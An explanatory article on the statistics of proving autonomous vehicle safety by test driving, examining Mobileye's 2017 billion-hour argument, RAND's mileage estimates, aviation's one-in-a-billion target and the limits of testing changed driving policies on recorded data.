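# Why test driving alone cannot prove an autonomous vehicle safe, and why each software change reopens the question

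## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, within the conditions its makers designed it for, with no human standing by to take over. The obvious way to find out whether such a vehicle is safe is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count its crashes. This works fairly well for minor crashes but mostly fails for deaths, because human drivers very rarely kill anyone in any given mile. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock put the rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 92 million miles. Google's test cars had by then driven some 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death, but cars ten times as deadly as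 the average human driver would probably also have covered that distance without killing anyone.

Engineers knew about this problem before self-driving cars were a concern. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood for the point that brute-force testing is not a practical way to establish the safety of highly critical systems. Self-driving cars add a second problem because their makers keep changing the software. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, combined both problems in one short argument.

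### The argument of 2017

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of deaths caused by human drivers at about one per million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They assume that society will not accept machines that kill as often as people do, and will require a rate a thousand times lower, one death per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The amount of driving needed to verify a rate is inversely proportional to that rate (the paper includes a short lemma on the probability theory). Verifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. If the engineers then change the planning software, the new software needs the same amount of driving again.

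Kalra and Paddock imagine a test fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night, all year. That fleet would need more than 1,100 years to drive a billion hours.

The argument makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is an estimate of how much driving a single version of the software needs, where a version is one fixed state of the driving software, as released to a fleet. The second is that this driving does not count for the next version. Like a phone, a car that installs an update is the same machine running a different version. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that Google and Tesla had both updated their software during their test programmes, so the newest version had driven fewer miles than the totals the companies claimed.

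Statistics determine how many hours of test driving are needed, but whether those hours carry over to new software depends on how the change affects the car's behaviour in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do. The first, which is particular to machines that move among people, is that a car interacts with the road users around it, so engineers cannot test its planning offline against stored data and must collect fresh miles. The second, which would apply to almost any software, is that when even a single line of planning code changes, nobody can know whether the change has introduced a failure that was absent from the first thirty billion miles. Neither reason quite proves that the old miles are useless, because they may still provide some evidence of safety even if they cannot rule out a new failure.

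They also object that some miles are weaker evidence of safety than others. A developer can accumulate miles on empty roads, where the software never has to deal with other road users, and the total will look just as impressive.

### The target behind the billion hours

The billion hours of driving are needed to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a figure a thousand times smaller for showing that an autonomous vehicle is as safe as a human driver, something over a million hours, or 30 million miles. People retelling the argument can easily confuse the two figures and give the false impression that a company must drive thirty billion miles to show that its vehicle is as safe as an ordinary motorist.

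The argument depends heavily on the factor of a thousand, which has little support. The authors call it a reasonable assumption about what society will accept. In a footnote, they say it was inspired by the fatality rate of airbags and by aviation standards, and they give 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing comes off an aircraft in mid-air. But that is the probability of one kind of component failure, whereas a car's fatality rate covers everything that can go wrong in driving. The authors are also inconsistent about what they count. They use 10⁻⁶ for the chance of a death in one place and the chance of a fatal accident in another, although a single crash can kill several people. At one point, they also use 10⁻⁹ for the chance of an unsafe decision by the vehicle that leads to a death. That last change matters because, as the same paper points out, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop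 the cars around it from hitting it, so even a flawless driver would have a fatality rate above zero.

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) reports a calculation by Koopman and colleagues that reaches the same number in a different way. They suppose a fleet of a million vehicles, each used for one hour a day, and a public that will tolerate one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days. The fleet must then run a billion hours between catastrophes. This calculation is based on how often the public would tolerate a catastrophe rather than on a comparison with human drivers. It makes a strict target look less arbitrary, because at Mobileye's human rate of one death per million hours, the same fleet would kill one person a day on average.

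Mobileye also argued for the high standard in public. When Shashua, the company's chief executive, presented the paper in Seoul in October 2017, he and Shalev-Shwartz published an open advertisement. Solomon reported in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars* that it called for a standard "inordinately better than what we humans exhibit today". The following year, a week after a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, Mobileye repeated in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that society expects more of these vehicles than of human drivers.

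Mobileye has since lowered at least the statistical part of its stated requirement. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), who made the billion-hour argument with a third co-author, ask that the average time between failures be at least as long as that of human drivers. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient, because the human average includes people who drink or text at the wheel. They therefore also require the maker to eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about what it counts as unreasonable.

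### Deaths per hour and deaths per mile

A fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the amount of driving, measured in hours or miles. In an hour, a taxi on a motorway at 60 miles per hour travels six times as far as one in a city at 10. If every mile carried the same risk, the motorway taxi would have six times the city taxi's fatality rate per hour but the same rate per mile.

To turn hours into miles one multiplies by an average speed, and the speed is an assumption. Mobileye's authors used 30 miles per hour; Kalra and Paddock used 25, which would make a billion hours 25 billion miles. This also allows a check on the starting figure. At 30 miles per hour, RAND's one death in 92 million miles comes to one death in about 3 million hours. The round figure of one per million hours therefore makes human drivers look about three times as deadly as they are. (For it to be right, Americans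 would have to average 92 miles per hour.)

A factor of three hardly matters to an argument about orders of magnitude. It matters more for the comparison with human drivers, where the required mileage is close to what real fleets can drive. Mobileye's estimate for parity is 30 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, who use the lower death rate and require 95% confidence, get 275 million miles without a death. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a vehicle architecture that engineers can verify is safe, compared the 20 million miles Waymo then claimed with RAND's figure and found them far short, though they were two-thirds of Mobileye's.

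The choice of event changes the answer even more. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* calculates roughly one accident with injuries per 50,000 hours, based on 3.2 trillion miles a year, 6 million such accidents and an average speed of 10 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, the same accidents would come every 18,000 hours. The 6 million also looks more like a count of all reported crashes, since Kalra and Paddock's rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles works out at about 5.7 million a year, against 2.3 million reported injuries. To interpret a figure for "hours between failures", a reader needs to know what counted as a failure and how fast the cars were going.

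### Sensing, driving policy and the loop between them

The claim that old miles do not count for new software rests on dividing the software into parts. Sensing, which Mobileye also calls perception, uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to work out what is around the vehicle. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes the output of sensing as a model of the surroundings, which includes the positions of other objects, kerbs and barriers, the drivable paths, and the meaning of signs and lights. The driving policy, or planner, uses that model to decide what the vehicle does next.

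On its safety methodology page, Mobileye uses an everyday example to distinguish sensing from driving policy. Two people asked whether there is a car in front will agree, but they may disagree about whether to yield to a car at a junction or take the right of way, and neither need be plainly wrong. Sensing has a right answer that an engineer can check, while a driving policy involves a guess about what will happen next, and what happens next depends partly on the car's own actions.

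When a driver changes lanes in dense traffic, her actions affect what other drivers do, and their responses affect what she sees and does a second later. Suppose she needs to move left and there is no gap. She indicates, edges over a little, and watches the car behind in that lane. Its driver may ease off and let her in, or he may close up, depending on how early she starts edging over, how fast she moves, and whether she seems to mean it. If he closes up, she drifts back and tries again.

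An autonomous vehicle in traffic is a closed-loop system, meaning that its outputs change the inputs it receives later. A car makes progress in a busy city partly by influencing other people. Engineers could try to break the loop by having the car wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule because in most societies such a car would be over-cautious and hold up traffic.

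The same distinction divides the tests. In Britain, learner drivers sit a hazard-perception test, in which they watch film clips and click when they see a danger developing. The clip runs on regardless of the clicking. An open-loop test of driving software works like that: it uses recorded driving, and the software's decisions do not change what happens next. The learner's practical test takes place on real roads, and if she pulls out too sharply she has a braking van to deal with. That is a closed-loop test, in which decisions do have consequences, and engineers can run one on the road or in simulation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw the same comparison with human driving tests, which take place in real traffic because only there can an examiner see how a candidate copes with other people. (Engineers also speak of a "closed loop" when a company collects data from its fleet, retrains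 its software on them and sends the result back out to the cars; that meaning plays no part in the argument.)

The authors argue that testing must start again after each change to the planning and control software. They exempt sensing, which they think engineers can test efficiently on recordings, because a pedestrian in a stored video is there whatever the car does next. But if a change to the driving policy makes the car edge across slightly more boldly, other drivers will respond to a manoeuvre that none of them met during the earlier miles. The authors accept that a simulator could avoid the need to start again if it reproduced human driving in all its variety, including reckless driving, but they believe that validating such a simulator would be harder than building a safe car.

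### Who uses the argument, and for what

Mobileye's researchers used this argument to make the case for a formal model of safe driving. They reasoned that the industry needs such a model if mileage cannot settle whether a driving policy is safe, and they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules that engineers can prove a car follows. They wanted carmakers and regulators to adopt it, so a high estimate of the test mileage required helped their case. That is a reason to examine the thousandfold target closely, but not much of a reason to doubt that proving safety by mileage is difficult. Kalra and Paddock had no such model to promote and took human parity as their benchmark, yet they still found that their 100-car fleet would need about twelve and a half years to drive the 275 million miles.

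Other engineers have since used the point about software changes to motivate their own methods. *Certified Control* says that any change to the code will invalidate the statistical evidence. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), which proposes generating test scenarios that lean towards rare and awkward situations, makes the weaker claim that each change will undermine the evidence, which may still leave it worth something.

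Kalra and Paddock drew a more open-ended conclusion than Mobileye did. They called for other methods to supplement road testing, including accelerated tests, simulation, mathematical modelling and trials of particular scenarios, and they warned that even all of these might leave a vehicle's safety uncertain when it goes on sale. They were therefore interested in pilot studies, with the liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and in what they call adaptive regulation, meaning rules that a regulator plans from the start to review and revise as evidence comes in. Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving is not sufficient evidence by itself, but, as the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* fairly complains, commentators and the press have turned this into a belief that nobody will ever be able to test a self-driving car.

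## How many hours probability theory requires

Whether test driving can prove a self-driving car safe depends on how safe the car has to be and how sure people want to be. One short formula combines both quantities, and most of the mileage requirements people cite, from 30 million to 215 billion miles, come from that formula or a close variant.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a vehicle has a small, constant probability p of killing someone in each hour of driving. The chance of driving one hour without a death is 1 − p. If the hours are independent, the chance of driving n hours without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. If a vehicle kills once per million hours on average and drives for a million hours, pn = 1, so it has a 37% chance of killing nobody.

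An engineer whose vehicles have driven n hours without a death can rule out any death rate p for which the probability of such a record, e^(−pn), is below 5%. This is true of every rate for which pn exceeds 2.996 (the natural logarithm of 20), or roughly 3. She can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below p, she needs 3/p hours without a death.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular vehicle is safe. If many makers tested vehicles that were no safer than the limit, at most about one in twenty would pass. The required hours rise to 4.6/p for 99% confidence and fall to 0.7/p for 50%. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence when it tests components, which would require less than a quarter of the driving needed for 95%.

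Vehicles that are safe enough can also fail the test. A vehicle whose true rate is exactly p has a 95% chance of killing someone during the 3/p hours and so failing. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate must be about one-thirteenth of p. A test's power is its chance of detecting an improvement that really exists, and a failure-free test has very little power unless the vehicle is far safer than required. STAT T&E COE (2013), an American military centre for test methods, likewise warned that reliability tests in general fail acceptable systems when planners ignore power.

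### What the 2017 lemma proves

By this formula, establishing a rate of one death per million hours takes three million hours of driving, and establishing a rate of one per billion takes three billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a third of each figure because their lemma proves a weaker result.

Lemma 1 concerns an event that has probability p (less than 0.1) in each of 1/p independent trials. The chance that the event never happens is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for small x, that chance is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. For the tiny probabilities at issue here, it is close to 37%. The corollary applies this to two vehicles, one that crashes with probability p per hour and one that never crashes. After only 1/p hours of driving, there is a substantial chance that both have spotless records, in which case any fixed rule for judging them by those records will treat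 them alike.

The lemma therefore shows that 1/p hours are too few, but not how many would be enough. The paper's claim that 30 million miles would give "enough statistical evidence" of parity with human drivers goes further than the lemma. Driving that distance, about a million hours, without a death gives 63% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three times the distance, which raises the 30 billion miles to 90 billion.

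This error, if it is one, runs against Mobileye's interest. It helps explain why Mobileye's figure of 30 million miles for parity is so far below RAND's 275 million. About a factor of three comes from the confidence level, and the rest comes from RAND's lower estimate of the human death rate, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock start with the failure-free case. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, C is the confidence level, and n is the number of failure-free miles, then C = 1 − Rⁿ and n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). With the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. This is the 3/p formula with miles in place of hours.

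They regard that as a minimum, because real vehicles will sometimes kill people. They then ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If deaths happen independently, a count of x deaths has a typical chance error of √x, or 1/√x as a share of the count. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that error on either side, and setting 1.96/√x equal to 0.2 gives x = 96 deaths. A fleet that kills at the human rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths, and four times as far to measure the rate to within 10%.

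What most people want to know, though, is whether the vehicle is safer than a human driver. If H is the human rate and λ the vehicle's true rate, the mileage is

n = λ (z₁ + z₂)² / (H − λ)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ sets the power. With z₂ at zero, a vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 5 billion miles, but the power is only 50%, so half of all such vehicles would fail through bad luck. Raising the power to 80% (z₂ = 0.842) takes 11 billion miles. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, which is why small improvements are so expensive to prove. A vehicle that is 5% safer needs 215 billion miles.

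The table compares these results with Mobileye's target, all at 95% confidence. The last column gives the average number of people the test fleet would kill at the safety level in that row.

| What the test has to show | Miles | Hours at 30 mph | Deaths along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 9 million | None allowed |
| Rate to within 20%, for a vehicle at the human rate | 8.8 billion | 294 million | 96 |
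| Rate below the human one, for a vehicle 20% safer (50% power) | 5 billion | 166 million | 43 |
| The same, with 80% power | 11 billion | 378 million | 99 |
| Rate below the human one, for a vehicle 5% safer (80% power) | 215 billion | 7.2 billion | about 2,200 |
| Rate no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour | 90 billion | 3 billion | None allowed |

To prove a 20% improvement on human drivers by driving alone, a company's vehicles would have to drive far enough to kill about 100 people. Human drivers would have killed about 124 over the same distance. Proving a 5% improvement would take more than twice as many hours as proving Mobileye's target of a thousandfold improvement.

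Injuries and ordinary crashes happen often enough that the test mileage required is manageable. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, at the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show parity. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. Injuries and crashes used in place of deaths are called surrogate outcomes, and they are useful only if they rise and fall with deaths. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every minor crash will look worse than it should against the official human figures.

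They also point out that a regulator could use an easier test, called non-inferiority, which requires showing only that the vehicle is at most slightly worse than human drivers, even if the regulator expects it to be better. They give no figures for this test, but by their formula, if the vehicle is really 20% safer than human drivers and the regulator would tolerate one up to 10% more dangerous, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion.

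All the comparisons with human drivers use the American death rate for 2013. With a newer rate, the required miles would change in inverse proportion. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the failure-free bound would be 250 million miles and the 11 billion miles would drop to about 10 billion. At 1.0, they would be 300 million and 12 billion. The rate would have to double to halve any of these figures, so an update would not alter the argument.

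### A vehicle that is much safer than a human driver

Makers of autonomous vehicles hope for much more than a 20% improvement. For a vehicle 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula with 80% power gives 177 million miles, which must be too low, because even a vehicle that never kills anyone needs 275 million. Over 177 million miles, drivers with the human death rate would cause 1.9 deaths on average and have a 14% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would give only 86% confidence.

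The formula fails because it assumes that the number of deaths follows a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock say that this approximation suits counts above 30. A vehicle that is 80% safer would cause an average of 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles, which is far too few for the approximation to work. They nevertheless apply the formula in their charts to improvements as large as 90%, for which it gives 70 million miles.

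A tester can calculate the required distance exactly with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k independent events as e^(−μ)μᵏ/k! when the average number is μ. The tester decides in advance how many deaths to allow, then finds the distance over which a driver who causes deaths at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of causing that many or fewer.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Hours at 30 mph | Chance that a vehicle 80% safer passes |
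|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 9.2 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 14.5 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 19.3 million | 87% |

The vehicle must drive 578 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of passing, more than three times the approximate figure. The approximation is much closer for small improvements, where deaths number in the dozens. For a 20% improvement, an exact calculation gives a little over 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

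The tester has to choose the row before the driving starts. A company might plan for no deaths, then extend the test to 435 million miles after one death and to 578 million after a second. Each row on its own carries a 5% risk of passing a vehicle that is no better than a human driver, but for a company willing to extend the test twice, the risk is about 9%.

Nineteen million hours is still a lot of driving, but it is only a twentieth of what the vehicle that is 20% safer needs. The safer a vehicle is, the less driving it takes to show that it is safer than human drivers. A vehicle that met Mobileye's target of being a thousand times safer than human drivers would almost certainly pass the nine-million-hour test of whether it is at least as safe as they are. Showing that it is a thousand times safer, rather than, say, fifty times, would take billions of hours.

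### Older results on software that must almost never fail

Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli began by explaining how a program can have a probability of failure even though software does not wear out. Any fault is there from the first day, and the same input always meets the same fault. But the inputs come from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so the failures are unpredictable too. If a program runs K times an hour and each input has a small chance p of exposing a fault, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−Ktp), the same exponential as before.

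Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A laboratory testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With ten copies the wait would be 114,000 years, and with ten thousand it would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

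Cars are cheaper and there are many more of them. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would cover three billion hours in a little over eight years. A large commercial fleet could therefore drive enough hours to test the 10⁻⁹ target, but the public would be riding in the cars throughout those eight years.

Butler and Finelli also tried to predict how a program's failure rate would fall as programmers fixed its faults, instead of waiting for the failures. In one experiment they used, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the rate an aircraft would need. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of running the program. For the five other programs in the experiment, finding the last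 fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extending the trend therefore saves hardly any time, even on the generous assumption that it holds perfectly.

Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early in testing, and those that remain cause failures rarely, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports data from the testing of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of operation.

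Unlike RAND, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to interpret clean records. In this approach, an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They found that if the observer initially has no idea of the rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

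This looks more lenient than three billion hours, but it concerns how long the program will probably last, not what failure rate one can be 95% sure of. To be 95% sure of a rate p, the same observer again needs 3/p hours, so the two schools of statistics agree here. An observer can get by with less testing only by starting with very good reasons to think the system safe. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to show an average life of a million hours by testing for only a thousand has to more or less believe in the million hours from the start.

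They also saw the problem of software changes, 24 years before Mobileye's paper. After a programmer fixes a fault, nobody can be sure that the fix has not created another, possibly a far worse one. The only way they could see to regain confidence was to run the altered program for a long time and watch for failures caused by the fix.

Later writers cited this work by Littlewood and Strigini as setting a fixed limit on what testing could show, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected that they had never claimed such a limit. They had shown how much failure-free running a given claim needs at a given confidence level, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. They stood by their main message but complained that some requirements had become even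 stricter in the meantime.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Mobileye took 10⁻⁹ partly from aviation. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) traces the figure to the accident record of the 1970s, when aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours of operation. Regulators attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, or four per ten million hours. They wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set a target of one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

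The 10⁻⁹ figure is the allowance for only one of a hundred ways of failing, and the improvement over the existing record was a factor of four. Applying the regulators' steps to a car's whole driving system, without dividing by a hundred, gives a target of about four times safer than people, not a thousand times.

Designers apply the probability targets to an aircraft's equipment and systems, so a wing coming off in mid-air is not a good illustration of them. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that applicants need not take account of the relevant rule, section 25.1309, when showing that an aircraft meets its structural requirements. An earlier FAA circular on the same rule first classified failures in words, as probable, improbable or extremely improbable.

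Mobileye borrowed the 10⁻⁹ figure for self-driving car software from aviation, but aircraft makers did not prove by testing that their own software met it, and they did not have to. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour did not cover software faults. They later summed up the approach of the time, with some malice, as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could demonstrate it, and certifying the software by some other method that was not good enough.

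All this supports the objection that 10⁻⁹ is an arbitrary target for cars, but there is a case for it. Littlewood and Strigini defended the aviation figure by calculating that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a single such failure over 30 years, which does not seem too much to ask when each aircraft has many critical systems. For cars, Americans drive about 100 billion hours a year, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. If autonomous vehicles did all that driving at 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, they would kill about 100 people a year instead of more than 32,000. Many people would consider that a reasonable goal, but few would insist on it before letting a machine replace a worse driver.

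The hours required rise in proportion to the safety target. Even showing parity with human drivers takes about 9 million hours without a single death, while showing that a vehicle is ten times safer takes 92 million and a hundred times safer takes 920 million. Testing against the strictest target is hopeless. Testing against a lower one would still take very long, but is perhaps feasible for a company with thousands of vehicles already on the road. How low to set the target is not for statisticians to decide. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could openly accept a less strict requirement at the start of a system's life, as a political decision about risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to cover a strict one.

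### What the calculation assumes

The formulas treat driving as a long series of identical, independent draws. Real driving is less tidy.

The failure rate varies with conditions and is higher at night and on ice. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate makes the problem harder, because the tester then has to estimate a rate for every point in time. This matters less for a record with no failures, because the 3/n bound still holds for the average rate over the hours driven if deaths remain independent. But the bound does not carry over to next year's driving if the roads or the software have changed by then.

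Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls the RAND paper dated and lists problems that have since emerged for such calculations. He puts software updates at the top of the list, because they may happen as often as weekly and each may invalidate the driving experience gathered before it. A company that replaced its software every week and wanted to show parity for each version separately would need about 55,000 cars driving day and night to complete nine million hours in a week.

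It is also doubtful that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes one mistake after another when driving conditions suddenly change. In a fleet, every car runs the same version of the software, so a storm can expose the same fault in hundreds of them on the same evening. If deaths came in groups of three, fatal episodes would be a third as frequent at the same death rate. A fleet would then have to drive 825 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to provide equally strong evidence.

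Salako and Zhao found that assuming that trials are independent does no harm in some cases and makes the assessment too optimistic in others. They also found situations in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen because scattered failures are some evidence that the trials are independent, while an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the vehicle has not yet faced hard conditions.

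The number of miles required also depends on where they are driven. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, assume that a maker tests evenly across all the conditions for which it designed the vehicle, but they acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that a skewed test may lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose that difficult roads account for a tenth of all miles and half of all deaths. A company that tests only on the other roads should compare its vehicle with the human rate there, which is 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. It then needs 495 million failure-free miles, rather than the 275 million needed for comparison with the national average. Using the national average would overstate how well the vehicle compares with human drivers, and the company would still learn nothing about the difficult roads.

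RAND's benchmark covers all American driving, including motorcycles. Motorcyclists die about 20 times as often per mile as road users in general, so excluding them lowers the human fatality rate and raises the required mileage. Kalra and Paddock included them because they were assessing vehicles that can drive anywhere a person can, and because such vehicles might replace motorcycles or avoid hitting them. A taxi service confined to one city should have a different benchmark.

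The human death rate used as the benchmark is also uncertain, because one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. With 32,719 deaths nationwide, the chance error is about half a percent, which hardly matters, but in a city with forty deaths a year it would be about 16%, enough to affect the comparison.

RAND's point that the benchmark moves is more troublesome. US traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became better at protecting people. RAND's hundred cars need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. If the human rate kept falling at the same pace, it would drop by about a quarter in that time, to about 0.8, and the cars would need to drive another 100 million miles.

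Koopman distrusts the benchmark for a different reason. Human death rates vary so much with the driver, the road and the car that a company can choose a flattering rate, and it has a strong incentive to do so. For example, it could compare its vehicles on easy roads with human drivers on all roads. He adds that the public may reject a vehicle with a good average safety record if it shifts risk onto other people, such as pedestrians, or drives in a way that would count as negligent in a human.

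## Why recorded driving cannot test a changed driving policy

A company whose cars have driven nine million hours will usually have recordings of much of that driving, including camera images, lidar scans and the positions of everything nearby. Its engineers can more or less test new sensing software by running it on those recordings, which takes some computing time instead of another nine million hours on the road. They mostly cannot test a new driving policy this way, because the recordings show only how other traffic behaved around cars using the old policy.

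### Sensing on old recordings

Engineers can test a retrained pedestrian detector by running it on last year's images and comparing its output with labels people have since added. The images are as good a test of the new detector as they were of the old one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues qualify this in a footnote, noting that a car's actions affect where its cameras are and therefore what they record. A policy that follows lorries more closely, for instance, will get more images of lorries and fewer of the road ahead. They suggest getting round this with data augmentation, which means altering recorded data to produce examples the car never recorded.

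Engineers can now build a three-dimensional model of a recorded street and render images from positions the car never occupied. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) tested such images on a planner that also labels the road, pavements and vehicles around it. Its labels scored 46.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones on real images, 37.6 on rendered images of the same views, and 36.9 on rendered images from shifted positions. Rendering lowered the score by 8.4 points, and moving the camera lowered it by only another 0.7.

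The planner's driving plans showed the opposite pattern. Rendering lowered their score only from 62.3 to 61.0, but shifting the car's position lowered it to 44.2. This result comes from only one planner, but it fits the asymmetry that the 2017 argument assumes.

Even a change to sensing can be only partly tested on recorded driving, because the driving policy acts on what the car senses. If a new detector detects pedestrians half a second sooner, the car brakes sooner, and the driver behind has to respond. Recordings can show whether the detector is accurate, but not how other traffic will respond to the earlier braking.

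Some software has no separate sensing part to test on its own. In an end-to-end planner, a single neural network turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands, so retraining it always changes the driving policy. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that a system can be tested part by part only if it has separate parts.

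### How small errors grow

A human driver who drifts a little to the left corrects it without thinking. A policy trained to imitate recordings of good drivers may have been trained on no examples of that position, because good drivers are seldom in it. Its next decision is then likely to be slightly worse, which takes the car still further from anything in the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose that a policy makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation that the human driver met. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, and all its later decisions are wrong too. Over T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and a mistake at step t spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The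 expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the time driven. (Their own bound is the simpler and looser εT².)

A policy that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it will make 0.1 wrong decisions on average. If it never recovers, so that every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, it will average about 50. An open-loop test cannot distinguish the two cases, because it returns the car to the human driver's path before every decision and so measures only ε, the error rate on that path.

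Real policies fall somewhere between these extremes. If a policy usually recovers within a few steps, the number of wrong decisions grows roughly in proportion to time. But engineers can find out how well a policy recovers only by letting it make mistakes and watching what it does next.

### Reweighting old recordings

Statisticians can use data from one policy to evaluate another. If the old policy sometimes edged into a gap and sometimes waited, and the new one will edge in more often, engineers can give more weight to the recorded drives in which the car edged in. For each step of a drive, they divide the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would take it, then multiply these ratios to get the drive's weight. Other drivers respond to what the car does and not to the software behind it, so the probabilities of their reactions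 are the same under both policies and cancel. In principle, engineers can therefore account for those reactions without modelling them.

Because the factors multiply, most weights shrink to almost nothing over a long drive and a few become enormous, so a handful of drives determine the whole estimate. The average weight is 1, so dividing the number of recorded drives by the average squared weight, or second moment, gives the effective sample size. Suppose that at every step the old policy edged in half the time and the new one does so 66% of the time. The second moment then grows by 10% per step. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, it reaches 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, so 14,000 recorded drives give about as much information as one drive with the new policy. For a twenty-second drive, it would take about 190 million recorded drives.

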